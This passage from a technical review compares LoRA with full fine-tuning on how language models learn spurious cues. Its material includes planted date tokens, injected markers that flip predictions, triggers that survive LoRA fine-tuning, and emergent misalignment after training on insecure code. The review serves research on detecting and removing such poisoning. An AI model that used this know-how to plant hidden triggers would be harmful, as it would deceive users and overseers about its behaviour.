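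Because t cannot exceed 1, each reported gap also sets an upper limit on c. The smallest model's gap of 20.14 points at rank 1 means it correctly classified at most 19.4% of the undated positive reviews. It had learned little beyond a rule that dated reviews are positive and undated ones negative, which on its own would give a gap of 25 points. Llama-3-8B had a gap of only 0.85 points on IMDB at rank 64. A model could have that gap if it correctly classified 96.6% of the undated positive reviews and labelled every dated review positive, or if it barely used the date.

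Low clean recall can itself be a result of reliance on the dates. In the training data, two thirds of the undated reviews were negative, so a model could treat the absence of a date as evidence against a positive label. To distinguish this from slow learning, its clean recall could be compared with that of a model trained for the same number of steps on reviews without dates. The researchers trained models with no injection, but their tables give gaps rather than clean recall.

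With more classes, the tokens reach a smaller part of the test, so the largest possible gap shrinks. For balanced accuracy over K classes, the largest possible gap is 1/(2K). The gaps below are for the smallest model under aggressive injection.

| Dataset | Classes | Largest possible gap | Gap at rank 1 | Gap at rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 25 | 20.14 | 6.97 |
| Financial Classification | 3 | 16.7 | 0 | 5.89 |
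| CommonSenseQA | 5 | 10 | 9.49 | 9.96 |
| Bias in Bios | 28 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.85 |

On CommonSenseQA the model was near the ceiling at both ranks, so without the token it answered almost no questions in the tagged class correctly. The zeros on the other two datasets suggest that the rank-1 adapter had not yet learned the token either. A gap of 0.85 is nearly half of the maximum for 28 classes, though it is much smaller than 6.97.

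Longer training shows that the rank trend depends on task learning. Sekhsaria and colleagues trained the smallest model on IMDB with aggressive injection for up to 30,000 steps.

| Rank | Gap after 500 steps | Gap after 5,000 steps | Gap after 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.14 | 6.95 | 5.27 |
| 16 | 8.26 | 5.07 | 4.46 |
| 32 | 7.71 | 4.72 | 4.50 |
| 64 | 6.97 | 4.26 | 4.34 |

They read the table as evidence that longer training does not make a model immune, and the gap never disappears. But the difference between rank 1 and rank 64 shrinks from 13.17 points to 0.93. With ten times as many steps, rank 1 reaches almost the same gap that rank 64 had after 500 steps. If every tagged review was classified correctly throughout, clean recall at rank 1 rose from 19.4% to 78.9% while the token's control over the output didn't change.

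This counts against the limited-room hypothesis, at least for film reviews. A rank-1 update had enough capacity for most of the task but needed more training steps to learn it. According to the paper's appendix, the smaller models trained for 500 steps and all models trained until convergence, but the rank-1 adapter plainly had not converged by step 500.

Faster learning at higher rank could explain the light injection results too. A gap of 0.67 points for country names at rank 1 means that t was only 2.7 points above c, so the Arctic model was not yet following the token consistently. At rank 64 the difference was 12 points. Since clean accuracy stayed roughly flat in the light experiments on the smallest model, most of such an increase probably comes from t, which would make it a real increase in reliance. More rank helped the model learn the cue when each review had one token, but with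 many tokens per review the model had already learned the cue at rank 1, and more rank helped it learn the task. Repeating the light experiments with longer training would test this explanation. If it is right, the gap at rank 1 should rise.

Higher rank may have sped up learning only because of the scaling constant α, which neither work reports. If α rose in proportion to the rank, by Chen and colleagues' formula an early training step at rank 64 would have moved a layer's output about 64 times as far as one at rank 1. If α was constant, that effect disappears, but the runs labelled rank 64 might have used far fewer than 64 directions. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that with a constant α, LoRA may settle on low-rank solutions even when the rank r is set high.

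Larger models do not reliably have smaller gaps. Llama-3-8B's gap stayed below one point on IMDB at every rank, but a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had a gap of 12.26 points after 7,500 steps. The Mistral model must have missed at least 49% of the undated positive reviews.

Another experiment in the thesis measured more directly how much the planted token controlled predictions. It tested whether paraphrasing the training data with a language model would remove planted tokens. Paraphrasing often discarded dates and markup but tended to work names into the text. For example, "effective but too-tepid biopic Argentina" became a sentence about a biographical film on Argentina. The researchers picked eight cases in which more than 75% of the tokens had survived, and trained the small model DistilBERT on the paraphrased reviews with LoRA at rank 16. They then added to each test review the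 token that had been paired with the opposite class in training. This changed between 62.4% and 85.2% of the predictions, and accuracy dropped to between 0% and 3% in some cases.

Poor task learning can inflate the tagged-clean gap, which falls as clean accuracy improves, but it cannot inflate this measure in the same way. If the added token always forces the wrong answer in a two-class test, only the predictions that were right before can change, so the share that changes equals the model's clean accuracy. The experiment did not include full fine-tuning, but the same test would work well for comparing the methods.

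### Full fine-tuning on the same task

Mateos Salles reports full fine-tuning gaps for five of the models on IMDB, shown here in percentage points beside the LoRA gaps under aggressive injection.

| Model | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic, 22 million | 20.14 | 6.97 | 4.61 |
| OpenELM, 270 million | 18.51 | 1.70 | 1.46 |
| Arctic, 335 million | 11.61 | 4.02 | 4.31 |
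| OpenELM, 3 billion | 8.64 | 1.19 | 14.79 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1.38 | 1.10 | 6.23 |

On the three small models, full fine-tuning resembles LoRA at high rank and has a much smaller gap than LoRA at rank 1. On both 3-billion-parameter models, full fine-tuning has a larger gap than LoRA at any rank tested.

The thesis does not state the injection strength, number of steps or learning rate for the full fine-tuning runs, and any of these could change the comparison. For the 335-million-weight Arctic model, full fine-tuning had a gap of 4.31 points, far below rank 1's 11.61 under aggressive injection but close to rank 1's 4.21 under light injection with dates. If the full fine-tuning run used light injection, the two methods were practically equal. Training length matters as much for the smallest model, where rank 1 came within 0.66 points of the full fine-tuning figure after 30,000 steps.

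The learning rate might explain the two large gaps. OpenELM-3B's gap of 14.79 points means it recognised at most 41% of the undated positive reviews after full fine-tuning, whereas its gap with LoRA at rank 64 is consistent with 95%. Full fine-tuning usually needs a much lower learning rate than LoRA, so reusing the rate from the LoRA runs could have damaged the model's ability to do the task. Alternatively, full fine-tuning may have made the model depend more on dates. We can't tell from the gap which explanation is right, and we can't judge the variation between seeds from one figure per model.

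Even with these gaps in the record, the full fine-tuning baseline weakens the 2025 paper's main claim. Sekhsaria and colleagues describe LoRA as allowing shortcuts and conclude that the lowest-rank LoRA set-ups are the most vulnerable to aggressive injection. But planted dates also affected every fully fine-tuned model, and in three of the five cases the gap was larger than with LoRA at rank 64. The experiments show that LoRA can learn a planted token, but not that it is more prone to do so than full fine-tuning. If the full fine-tuning runs used aggressive injection, the claim about very low ranks fits the three small models after short training. It does not fit either of the 3-billion-weight models.

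The results for the larger models are more consistent with the retained-features hypothesis, which predicts less reliance on the cue with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. These results would be good evidence for the hypothesis if both methods had used tuned learning rates and reached the same clean accuracy.

Mateos Salles also tested DoRA, a variant of LoRA that splits each weight matrix into magnitudes and directions and applies the low-rank update to the directions. The thesis reports these gaps on IMDB, in percentage points.

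| Model and injection | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic, 22 million, light | 2.23 | 6.50 | 6.26 | 5.74 |
| Arctic, 22 million, aggressive | 14.34 | 6.66 | 6.16 | 6.18 |
| Arctic, 335 million, light | 5.34 | 3.94 | 3.80 | 3.60 |
| Arctic, 335 million, aggressive | 6.32 | 4.46 | 4.03 | 3.81 |

The effect is therefore not limited to plain LoRA. Under aggressive injection, DoRA's gaps are smaller than LoRA's at every rank. The difference is clearest at rank 1, where DoRA's gaps are 14.34 and 6.32 and LoRA's are 20.14 and 11.61. Training lasted only 500 steps, so this may again reflect faster learning of the task. From rank 16 upwards, light and aggressive injection give almost the same gaps, as one would expect if the models had learned the token fully in both cases and differed only in clean recall.

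These experiments all start from a base model that has no link between the token and the label. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) covers the reverse case, where someone has already trained a trigger into the base model and a user then adapts that model on clean data. LoRA often preserves the trigger's effect, while full fine-tuning removes more of it. According to the paper, low rank alone does not explain this well either.

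## Shortcuts in ordinary text datasets and where the weight change stores them

Real datasets contain spurious cues that nobody planted. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on one such cue and looked for the part of the weight change that makes a fully fine-tuned model rely on it.

The experiments used three models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. They also used four public datasets, without filtering or rebalancing them.

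| Dataset | Question for the model | Natural cue |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Is this online comment toxic? | mentions of identity groups are more common in toxic comments |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from the other? | the sentences share more words when it does |
| FEVER | Does the evidence support the claim? | the texts share more words when it does |
| QQP | Do two questions ask the same thing? | the questions share more words when they do |

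These cues are less clearly accidental than a date. Two questions made of the same words usually mean the same thing, so a model goes wrong only when it relies too heavily on word overlap.

The test sets gave equal weight to examples where the cue agrees with the label and examples where it does not, so overall accuracy is the average of the two groups' accuracies.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on CivilComments

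On CivilComments, Sun and Troitskii also trained the models with LoRA at ranks 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, using three seeds per rank. At every rank, accuracy and group gap were close to those of full fine-tuning. This is the most direct comparison of the two methods on a natural cue, because both used the same base models, training data and test sets.

Sun and Troitskii do not report LoRA's learning rate. They set the scaling factor α/r to 2 at every rank, and by Chen and colleagues' formula the best learning rate for rank 256 would then be a quarter of that for rank 16. If Sun and Troitskii used one learning rate throughout, some of their runs were poorly tuned.

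The match was less close at the lowest ranks. On the smallest model, LoRA at rank 16 sometimes had a smaller gap than full fine-tuning, but it was also less accurate, and both its gap and its accuracy rose with rank. Sun and Troitskii attribute the small gap to underfitting. With planted dates, poor task learning instead widened the gap, because those models learned the date before the task. On CivilComments, the gap grew with accuracy, which suggests that the models did not learn the cue much before the task.

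The tie fits neither hypothesis well. The limited-room hypothesis predicts the largest gap at the lowest rank, and the retained-features hypothesis predicts a smaller gap for LoRA than for full fine-tuning at equal accuracy. The tie probably occurred because every base model already recognises the names of identity groups. Full fine-tuning therefore didn't need to build a new detector, and a small update was enough to connect an existing one to the label.

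Two older fairness studies disagree on the related question of whether low-rank fine-tuning treats subgroups worse. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) found no consistent pattern of LoRA doing so. In one image model, LoRA did worse on Black faces in age classification, but the difference disappeared with a stronger base model. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) found that lower ranks widened the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups. The first study compared LoRA with full fine-tuning where LoRA could match its overall performance, which sometimes took a higher rank. The second suggests that low-rank models capture less of the training data, so underfitting may explain its result. Neither study isolates a specific cue that the models might rely on.

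### Keeping only the strongest pieces

Sun and Troitskii then tried to remove the cue from the fully fine-tuned models without any further training. For every weight matrix, their procedure is:

1. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get ΔW.
2. Decompose ΔW into its pieces and sort them by singular value.
3. Keep a fixed share of the strongest pieces and drop the rest.
4. Add what remains to the base weights.

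They tried shares from 90% down to 5%. For each model and dataset, they report the largest reduction in the group gap achieved while losing less than 2 points of accuracy. The reductions ranged from 23% (Gemma on MNLI) to 68% (Qwen-0.5B on CivilComments), and 11 of the 12 were above 30%. The best share was always between 5% and 20%. In the abstract, they report a gap up to five times smaller on CivilComments, but a 68% reduction makes it only about three times smaller.

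Although the paper calls the method label-free, only the truncation needs no labels. Choosing the best share requires labels to measure the gap at each one. Reporting the best result from a sweep also makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

The balanced CivilComments test, on which Qwen-0.5B scored about 81%, also doesn't show the accuracy a model can lose on other data when it relies less on a usually helpful cue. Suppose, with an invented gap of 20 points, that the model scored 91% where the cue agrees with the label and 71% where it does not. Reducing the gap by 68% at the same balanced accuracy would give 84.2% and 77.8%. On data where the cue agrees with the label 80% of the time, accuracy would then fall from 87.0% to 82.9%.

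Sun and Troitskii ran two controls. When they kept the weakest pieces instead (bottom-k), accuracy collapsed faster than the gap shrank. Keeping a random selection (random-k) gave results in between. The choice of pieces therefore matters, but the three versions keep the same number of pieces, not the same amount of the weight change. The strongest tenth always holds more of ΔW than a random tenth, and the weakest tenth holds less.

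The amount left matters because no small set of pieces dominated the weight changes. Size is commonly measured as energy, the sum of the squared singular values. In the feed-forward layers that Sun and Troitskii examined, the strongest 73% to 78% of the pieces held 90% of the energy. Random-matrix theory gives about 79% for pure noise in a matrix with the proportions of Qwen-0.5B's feed-forward layers. Keeping only the top tenth of such a flat spectrum discards at least a third of the energy, and about four fifths if the spectrum is pure noise. Truncation therefore shrinks the weight change a great deal as well as selecting from it.

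The spectra also looked almost the same for every dataset, so the singular values alone don't show where a cue is. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) similarly reports that the size and shape of a LoRA adapter's spectrum were not enough to identify its training objective without information about directions.

Sun and Troitskii tentatively suggest that broad, consistent patterns in the task produce the largest weight changes, while weaker and less consistent regularities, including spurious cues, fall in the tail of small singular values. They expected no such separation if the model learned only a cue. To test this, they put a fixed marker at the start of every negative IMDB review in the training data and fully fine-tuned the models.

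On a balanced test, fine-tuned Qwen-0.5B had an accuracy of 51% and a gap of 83 points, which works out to 92.5% correct where the marker agreed with the label and 9.5% where it did not. The base model had scored about 88% with almost no gap. As the researchers kept fewer pieces of the weight change, accuracy rose and the gap shrank. With 5% of them kept, accuracy was 87% and the gap was 4 points, close to the base model's results. On CivilComments, the gap had also shrunk, but accuracy had stayed flat.

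The marker was enough to fit the training labels, and the base model could already do the task, so fine-tuning had little else to add. The paper's claim that the marker was the only thing fine-tuning could learn is too strong, because the reviews still contained opinions.

In the marker experiment, the gap was still about 63 points with the strongest 20% of the pieces of the full update, but 4 points with the strongest 5%. The strongest 5% was not enough to make the model rely on the marker, even though the marker is a fixed cue that predicts the label perfectly.

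### Removing the strongest direction instead

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for the spurious part at the other end of the spectrum, in the single strongest piece of a LoRA update. Their method, GRASP, trains the model twice. The first run is ordinary LoRA. From each matrix's update, they take the strongest piece, with output direction u and input direction v, and discard the rest of the adapter. The second run starts again from the base model. At every step, they remove the part of the gradient G (the matrix that determines the training step) that lies along the saved piece:

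G' = G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ

The base weights keep whatever they already contained along that direction. GRASP only stops training from adding to it.

The earlier two-by-two matrix has one input for a date and one for a negative opinion. Truncating it to one piece keeps its response to the sum of the inputs and drops its response to their difference. If the matrix were a gradient and its strongest piece were the saved one, GRASP would do the opposite, dropping the response to the sum and keeping the response to the difference.

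The case for the strongest piece starts by splitting each training example's gradient into a spurious part and a task part. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the spurious part points the same way in every example and varies only in strength. The task part, they assume, is spread over many directions, because a real task has many subtopics. They also assume that the spurious part is much stronger on average, since it would surprise the pretrained model more. Write q for the average strength of the spurious part, m for that of the task part and D for the number of task directions. They prove that the strongest piece then overlaps with the true spurious direction by at least

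1 − 2m/(q√D)

minus an error that shrinks as the dataset grows, where 1 would be a perfect match. With 16 task directions and a spurious part five times as strong as the task part, the overlap is at least 0.9. If the spurious part is only half as strong as the task part, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing.

GRASP was tested on three datasets. Two of them cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad answer makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

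| Training data and model | Unwanted trait, LoRA | Unwanted trait, GRASP | Task score, LoRA | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, 32 billion weights | 59.1% misaligned answers | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice, 1.5 billion | 2.5% misaligned answers | 0.6% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial posts, 1.5 billion | 0.473 probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 |

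In the first two rows, a high task score means the model does the bad task it was trained for. On insecure code, GRASP scored 92.3% after three passes through the data, while ordinary LoRA was trained for about two. After two passes, GRASP scored 86.2%. It gave no misaligned answers in either case. Ordinary LoRA's 59.1% includes incoherent answers, and without them its rate was only 4.0%. The medical result rests on few cases, since misaligned answers fell from roughly 20 out of 800 to 5.

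The insecure-code experiment gives the best evidence that the strongest piece is special. When the researchers instead blocked a direction found with labelled examples, 9.8% of answers were misaligned after two passes. But none of the main comparisons blocks the second-strongest piece or a random one, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of direction matters.

A more basic difference from CivilComments is that the spurious factor in these experiments is a trait that most or all of the training answers share, such as a malicious persona. In CivilComments, it is a feature of the input, the mention of an identity, that correlates with one label. Identity mentions don't fit the assumption that most or all training examples share the factor, because many comments contain none, and training on a harmless comment that does contain one pushes the model away from using it as a cue for toxicity.

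### Why the cue might sit at either end

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the updates differ so much in rank. Sun and Troitskii kept the strongest 45 to 180 of the 900 pieces in a full update, while a rank-16 adapter has only 16 pieces in total. A cue could therefore lie in the strongest piece of a LoRA update and in the weak pieces of a full one. Sun and Troitskii argue that LoRA has to pack the task and the cue into the same few directions. LoRA also tends to add strong new directions to the weights, known as intruder dimensions, and a cue could lie in one of those.

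However, they compared truncated full updates with whole LoRA updates and did not check whether truncating a LoRA update also lowers its gap. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains*, tested a pruning method that drops the weak pieces of rank-16 adapters, though not on data with a known cue. Pruning to 90% of the energy had little effect, moving the average score from 68.0% to 68.8% on the target tasks and from 69.6% to 70.0% on other tasks.

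Another possibility is that a cue's strength determines where the weight change stores it. GRASP assumes that the spurious signal is stronger than the task signal, while Sun and Troitskii's explanation concerns weak and inconsistent signals. Mateos Salles's projection theory, in which a planted token needs only one direction, would also put a strong cue near the top. The experiments so far cover three of the four combinations.

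| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, consistent signal | Marker: the top 5% of pieces leave almost no gap | Persona: blocking the strongest piece removes most or all misalignment |
| Weaker natural cue | Keeping the top 5% to 20% cuts the gap by 23% to 68% | Not tested by truncation or GRASP |

The marker case is evidence that cue strength is not the whole explanation. The marker was as strong and consistent as a cue can be, but the top 5% of the full update did not store it.

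The third possibility is that truncation works largely by moving the model part of the way back to the base model. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from selective removal. The simplest way to move the model back is to shrink the whole weight change evenly, which gives the weights W + cΔW with c between 0 and 1. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) recommends c = 0.5 when there is no specific knowledge to guide the choice.

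Simply shrinking the weight change can leave one score flat while improving another, a pattern that Sun and Troitskii take as a sign of separate storage. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model fine-tuned to recognise birds scored 91.1 on its target data and 71.6 on a held-out set of birds. With its weights moved halfway back to the base model's, it scored 91.5 and 82.3. This result comes from a single seed, but it did not involve selecting directions. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) gives a theory of this effect in which the fine-tuned model has more spurious features and fewer core features than the base model.

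*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) compared truncation, which keeps only the pieces of ΔW that stand out clearly from the noise, with uniform shrinkage, which scales down all of ΔW equally. It studied forgotten abilities rather than spurious cues, using two models fully fine-tuned on seven tasks. Truncation restored 80.9% of the accuracy the models had lost on other benchmarks, and uniform shrinkage restored 76.3%. This difference was within the reported uncertainty, so choosing which pieces to keep had little detectable benefit for repairing the damage. Truncation kept more of the accidental gains on other benchmarks (73.1% against 55.8%), and both methods kept more than 97% of the accuracy on the target task.

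Tian and colleagues' main method evens out the singular values of a finished LoRA update. It raised the average target score by 4.1 points and the average on other tasks by 3.2, but it also made the update much weaker. They therefore ran a control that kept the relative sizes of the singular values and scaled down each matrix's update until its effect on typical inputs was equally weak. The control gained 4.7 and 2.9 points, so most of the apparent benefit of reshaping the spectrum came from shrinking the update. Shrinking may also explain some of Sun and Troitskii's results, because their truncation removed a large share of ΔW and their experiments lack this control.

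A partial return to the base model could also explain GRASP's political result, where both scores moved towards the base model's (0.336 for right-leaning answers and 1.69 for the task). It doesn't explain the result on insecure code, where GRASP removed the misaligned answers but the model still wrote vulnerable code 92.3% of the time, compared with 39.9% for the base model.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train one base model on CivilComments with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, each at its own best learning rate and to the same accuracy, then repeat the training with a planted cue at several strengths. They would remove strong, middling or weak pieces from each ΔW and compare every result with an evenly shrunken ΔW that has the same effect on the layer's output. If truncation works because of where the shortcut is stored, it should leave a smaller gap than shrinkage does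 at equal accuracy. If it works by moving the model partway back to its base weights, truncation and shrinkage should leave the same gap. If a cue's strength determines where it is stored, stronger planted cues should be stored in stronger pieces of ΔW. GRASP needs a similar check that blocks the second-strongest direction or a random one.

Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran a comparison of this kind on networks that learned several tasks in turn. They undid the part of each weight change that involved directions standing out from the noise. As a control, they undid the part that involved an equal number of other directions chosen at random. They then repeated the test with the two parts matched in energy. Undoing the part that stood out from the noise still did more damage to the newly learned task in 11 of 12 stages, so size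 alone did not explain its importance. They took the directions from the trained weights rather than from ΔW, and their experiment had no spurious cue, but the same design would work with a spurious cue.

### Which layers learn the cue

The weight change might also store a cue in particular layers. Sun and Troitskii truncated the weight change in only some layers. On CivilComments with Qwen-0.5B, truncating only the feed-forward layers or only the second half of the network reduced the gap by much of the amount that truncating every layer did. With Qwen-7B, no such part of the network was enough.

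Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied depth more closely in four image classifiers, each divided into six blocks. Their cues were a watermark on photographs of objects, the background behind a bird, and the link between gender and hair colour in portraits. They trained two copies of a network in parallel, one on clean data and one on data where the cue nearly always matched the label. The copies shared some blocks, which learned from only one of the two datasets. This let them measure how much of the extra error came from each part of the network.

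The small vision transformer DeiT-Ti had an error of 3.4% on clean test images after clean training and 17.5% after training with the watermark. Training the first three blocks only on clean images and the other three on watermarked ones removed about 81% of the extra error. The network had learned to encode the watermark in those early blocks.

In the reverse test, the first five blocks learned from watermarked images and only the last one from clean images. Again, about 81% of the extra error disappeared. Tsoy and Konstantinov describe this as the last block forgetting the core features. Since retraining that block alone restored most of the lost accuracy, the earlier blocks must still have represented the objects fairly well, and the last one had stopped using that information. Across the four architectures and three cues, the last block accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting when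 the cue was most common.

The location of the encoding varied much more. The fifth block accounted for 59% to 65% of the encoding of the link between gender and hair colour. No single block explained the extra error in any setting. For DeiT-Ti and the watermark, the blocks' separate contributions to encoding added up to about 150%, so the blocks depended heavily on one another.

When the first five blocks came from clean training and only the last learned from watermarked images, there was almost no extra error. This benefit may not carry over to methods that freeze the weights of a pretrained base model, because the five blocks had already learned the same task from clean data and a base model has not.

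The methods also differ in what they freeze. LoRA can update weights at any depth, so it can still build a detector for a new cue in the early layers, whereas a soft prompt can only use detectors the model already has. Restricting LoRA to the last few layers would be an intermediate case, and would protect against a new cue only if the network normally encodes that cue in earlier layers.

Tsoy and Konstantinov tried such remedies. In some runs they froze all blocks but one after a short period of ordinary training, and in others they raised or lowered the learning rate of particular blocks by a factor of three. Their measures of encoding and forgetting, with a few other variables, explained 32% of the variation in how well freezing worked, 36% for raising the learning rate and 54% for lowering it. They conclude that the choice of layers has to suit the dataset and the architecture. So even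 among image models there was no general rule about what to freeze, and nobody has run the same test on LoRA in a language model.

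## Which of two competing features gets learned

When a core feature and a spurious cue predict the training labels equally well, which one the model learns depends on the base model and the training method. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, claims that full fine-tuning has a strong *simplicity bias* on every task, meaning that it favours the simplest feature that predicts the label. The paper claims that LoRA has a *similarity bias*, meaning that it favours features that were already common in the pretraining data.

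Only the abstract appears to be public. It includes no figures and does not specify the models, tasks or features, so readers cannot examine the design or tell whether the two methods had well-tuned learning rates and similar accuracy. The rule is still worth considering because it makes the retained-features hypothesis more specific. If the rule is right, LoRA protects only against unfamiliar cues.

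### The same data with two different tasks

In this invented example, every negative review in the training data ends with the code "qzx7" and no positive review does. The code is a simpler feature than the reviewer's opinion, but it never appeared in the base model's pretraining text, where opinions are common.

The test set breaks the pattern, with 500 negative reviews that lack the code and 500 positive reviews that have it. The table shows results for each bias at its most extreme level.

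| Method | Feature it follows | Correct if the task is to find negative reviews | Correct if the task is to find reviews with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, simplicity bias | the code | 0 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| LoRA, similarity bias | the opinion | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

The two tasks have identical training examples and labels. In the first, the code is a spurious cue and LoRA is the better choice. In the second, a company wants to find the reviews from one supplier, which marks its reviews with the code. That supplier happened to send only negative reviews, so the opinion is now the spurious cue, and LoRA gets every test review wrong.

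Some natural cues, such as mentions of identity groups in CivilComments, are both familiar and simple. Both biases would favour such a cue, which is consistent with the tie Sun and Troitskii found on that dataset. Planted dates are a poor test of an unfamiliar cue because dates are common in pretraining text, even if their link to the label is new.

### What counts as simple after pretraining

Some of the evidence for simplicity bias comes from *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), which trained models on data in which several features each predicted the label. The models tended to strengthen one feature, usually the one easiest to decode from the network before training. Some relied on an easier feature even when a harder one predicted the label better. Training also suppressed the features that the models did not use, although many remained partly decodable.

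Which features are simple for a fine-tuned model depends on its pretraining. Telling Spanish from English, for example, might be trivial for a pretrained network but hard for an untrained one. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a finding by Lovering and colleagues that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model is predicted by how easy the feature is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for it. If pretraining makes common features easy to extract, the familiar feature will often also be the simple one, which makes a bias toward familiar features hard to distinguish from a bias toward simple ones.

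Pretraining also influences which feature a model learns when it is fine-tuned without LoRA. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa on sentences whose labels fitted a surface feature and a linguistic feature equally well. Control experiments had first checked that the model could learn each feature when only that feature predicted the label. With more pretraining, the models increasingly preferred the linguistic feature, but this took a great deal of pretraining data.

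*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches a compatible result in a simplified linear network. Depending on how the weights are initialised, fine-tuning may reuse the pretrained features with minimal adaptation or learn new ones independently of pretraining. In another regime it does neither, because pretraining has not created features that transfer.

LoRA can learn directions that the base model lacks. *From Behavior to Geometry* (2026) studied models adapted to identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. LoRA added new directions for separating the meanings, mostly in the middle layers and at the token positions that mattered for the task. The adapted models did well on their own domain but transferred poorly to others. *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026) likewise found, in a mathematical model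 of attention, that a rank-1 update uses information that the pretrained weights don't capture. Neither study made a familiar feature compete with an unfamiliar one, so LoRA might still be more likely to learn the familiar one when both are available.

LoRA might also have a simplicity bias of its own, as the limited-room hypothesis implies. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that LoRA transfers hidden preferences more strongly than full fine-tuning, and such a bias could help explain why.

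### Measuring the strength of a feature

Another group of researchers ran contests between features using the language model Qwen3-1.7B. They chose 37 features of text, including its language, its tone, whether it contains lies and whether it contains a particular inserted string. They built training data in which two features always agree. For example, one class might contain only Spanish code and the other only English prose. After training, they tested the classifier on the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code, where it has to follow one feature or the other. They did this for 663 pairs of features and trained on both ways of matching the two features' values, which made 1,326 contests.

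To score a contest, they took the natural logarithm of the odds that the classifier gave to one feature's answer over the other's, and averaged it over the two missing combinations. Suppose the classifier favours the answer that matches the language by 6 on Spanish prose and by 4 on English code. The score is then 5, which corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1. Each feature A gets a strength s_A, chosen so that the differences fit all the scores as closely as possible:

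score of A against B ≈ s_A − s_B

Each feature has a strength, much like a chess rating, and the difference between two strengths predicts which feature wins and by how much. If language had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3, a feature with a strength of 1 should lose to code by 2 and to language by 7. When the researchers fitted the strengths to all but one pair, they predicted the winner of the remaining pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned classifiers. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and flattery of the user were among the weakest.

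The researchers used full fine-tuning in all of these contests, so there is no comparison with LoRA. They compared it instead with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the frozen base model's internal activations. A probe can use only what the base model already represents. Which feature a probe relied on depended mostly on how far each feature moved the activations, averaged over the passage. Fully fine-tuned models relied on inserted strings and other exact marks much more than those averages would suggest. The feature strengths under the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.63, and the scores of individual contests had a correlation of 0.52.

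This resembles the contrast in the workshop abstract. With frozen weights, features that were already prominent were favored, and when every weight could change, simple marks did better. But much of the difference may come from probing activations averaged over all the tokens, since one inserted string in a long passage hardly changes that average. The researchers also trained probes on the final token, where the model is about to answer, in three other models. The feature rankings from these probes correlated with that of the fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B at 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for probes on the averaged activations of the same models.

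The researchers also added an instruction that named one feature and told the model to ignore every other property of the text. This usually made the fine-tuned classifiers rely more on the named feature, even when they had previously favoured the competing one, although naming a few of the strongest features made the classifiers rely on them less. The probes on averaged activations barely changed. An instruction in the training prompt can therefore change which feature full fine-tuning picks up, even if the examples and labels stay the same.

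Adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled according to the weaker feature, also helped. The classifiers then handled the remaining combination correctly in 69% of cases, but they usually failed if the original difference in strength was above about 12.7. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs gave the same answer to nearly every text. Training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the classifier relied on, so a comparison with LoRA would need several seeds when the features are similar in strength.

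An AI system did most of this work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. Their design would be a good test of the workshop claim. If LoRA has a similarity bias, the strengths should be closer to those of the final-token probes when measured with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and the difference should be largest for rare strings.

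### Examples that annotators dispute

The method may also affect which examples a model learns. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, followed the training loss on sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled. The label states whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Steele measured disagreement by the entropy of the votes,

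H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the share of annotators who chose label c. A split of 90 to 10 gives 0.33, and a split of 50, 40 and 10 gives 0.94. Examples below 0.4 count as clean and those at 0.7 or above as contested. An even split between two labels gives only 0.693, so every contested example received votes for all three labels.

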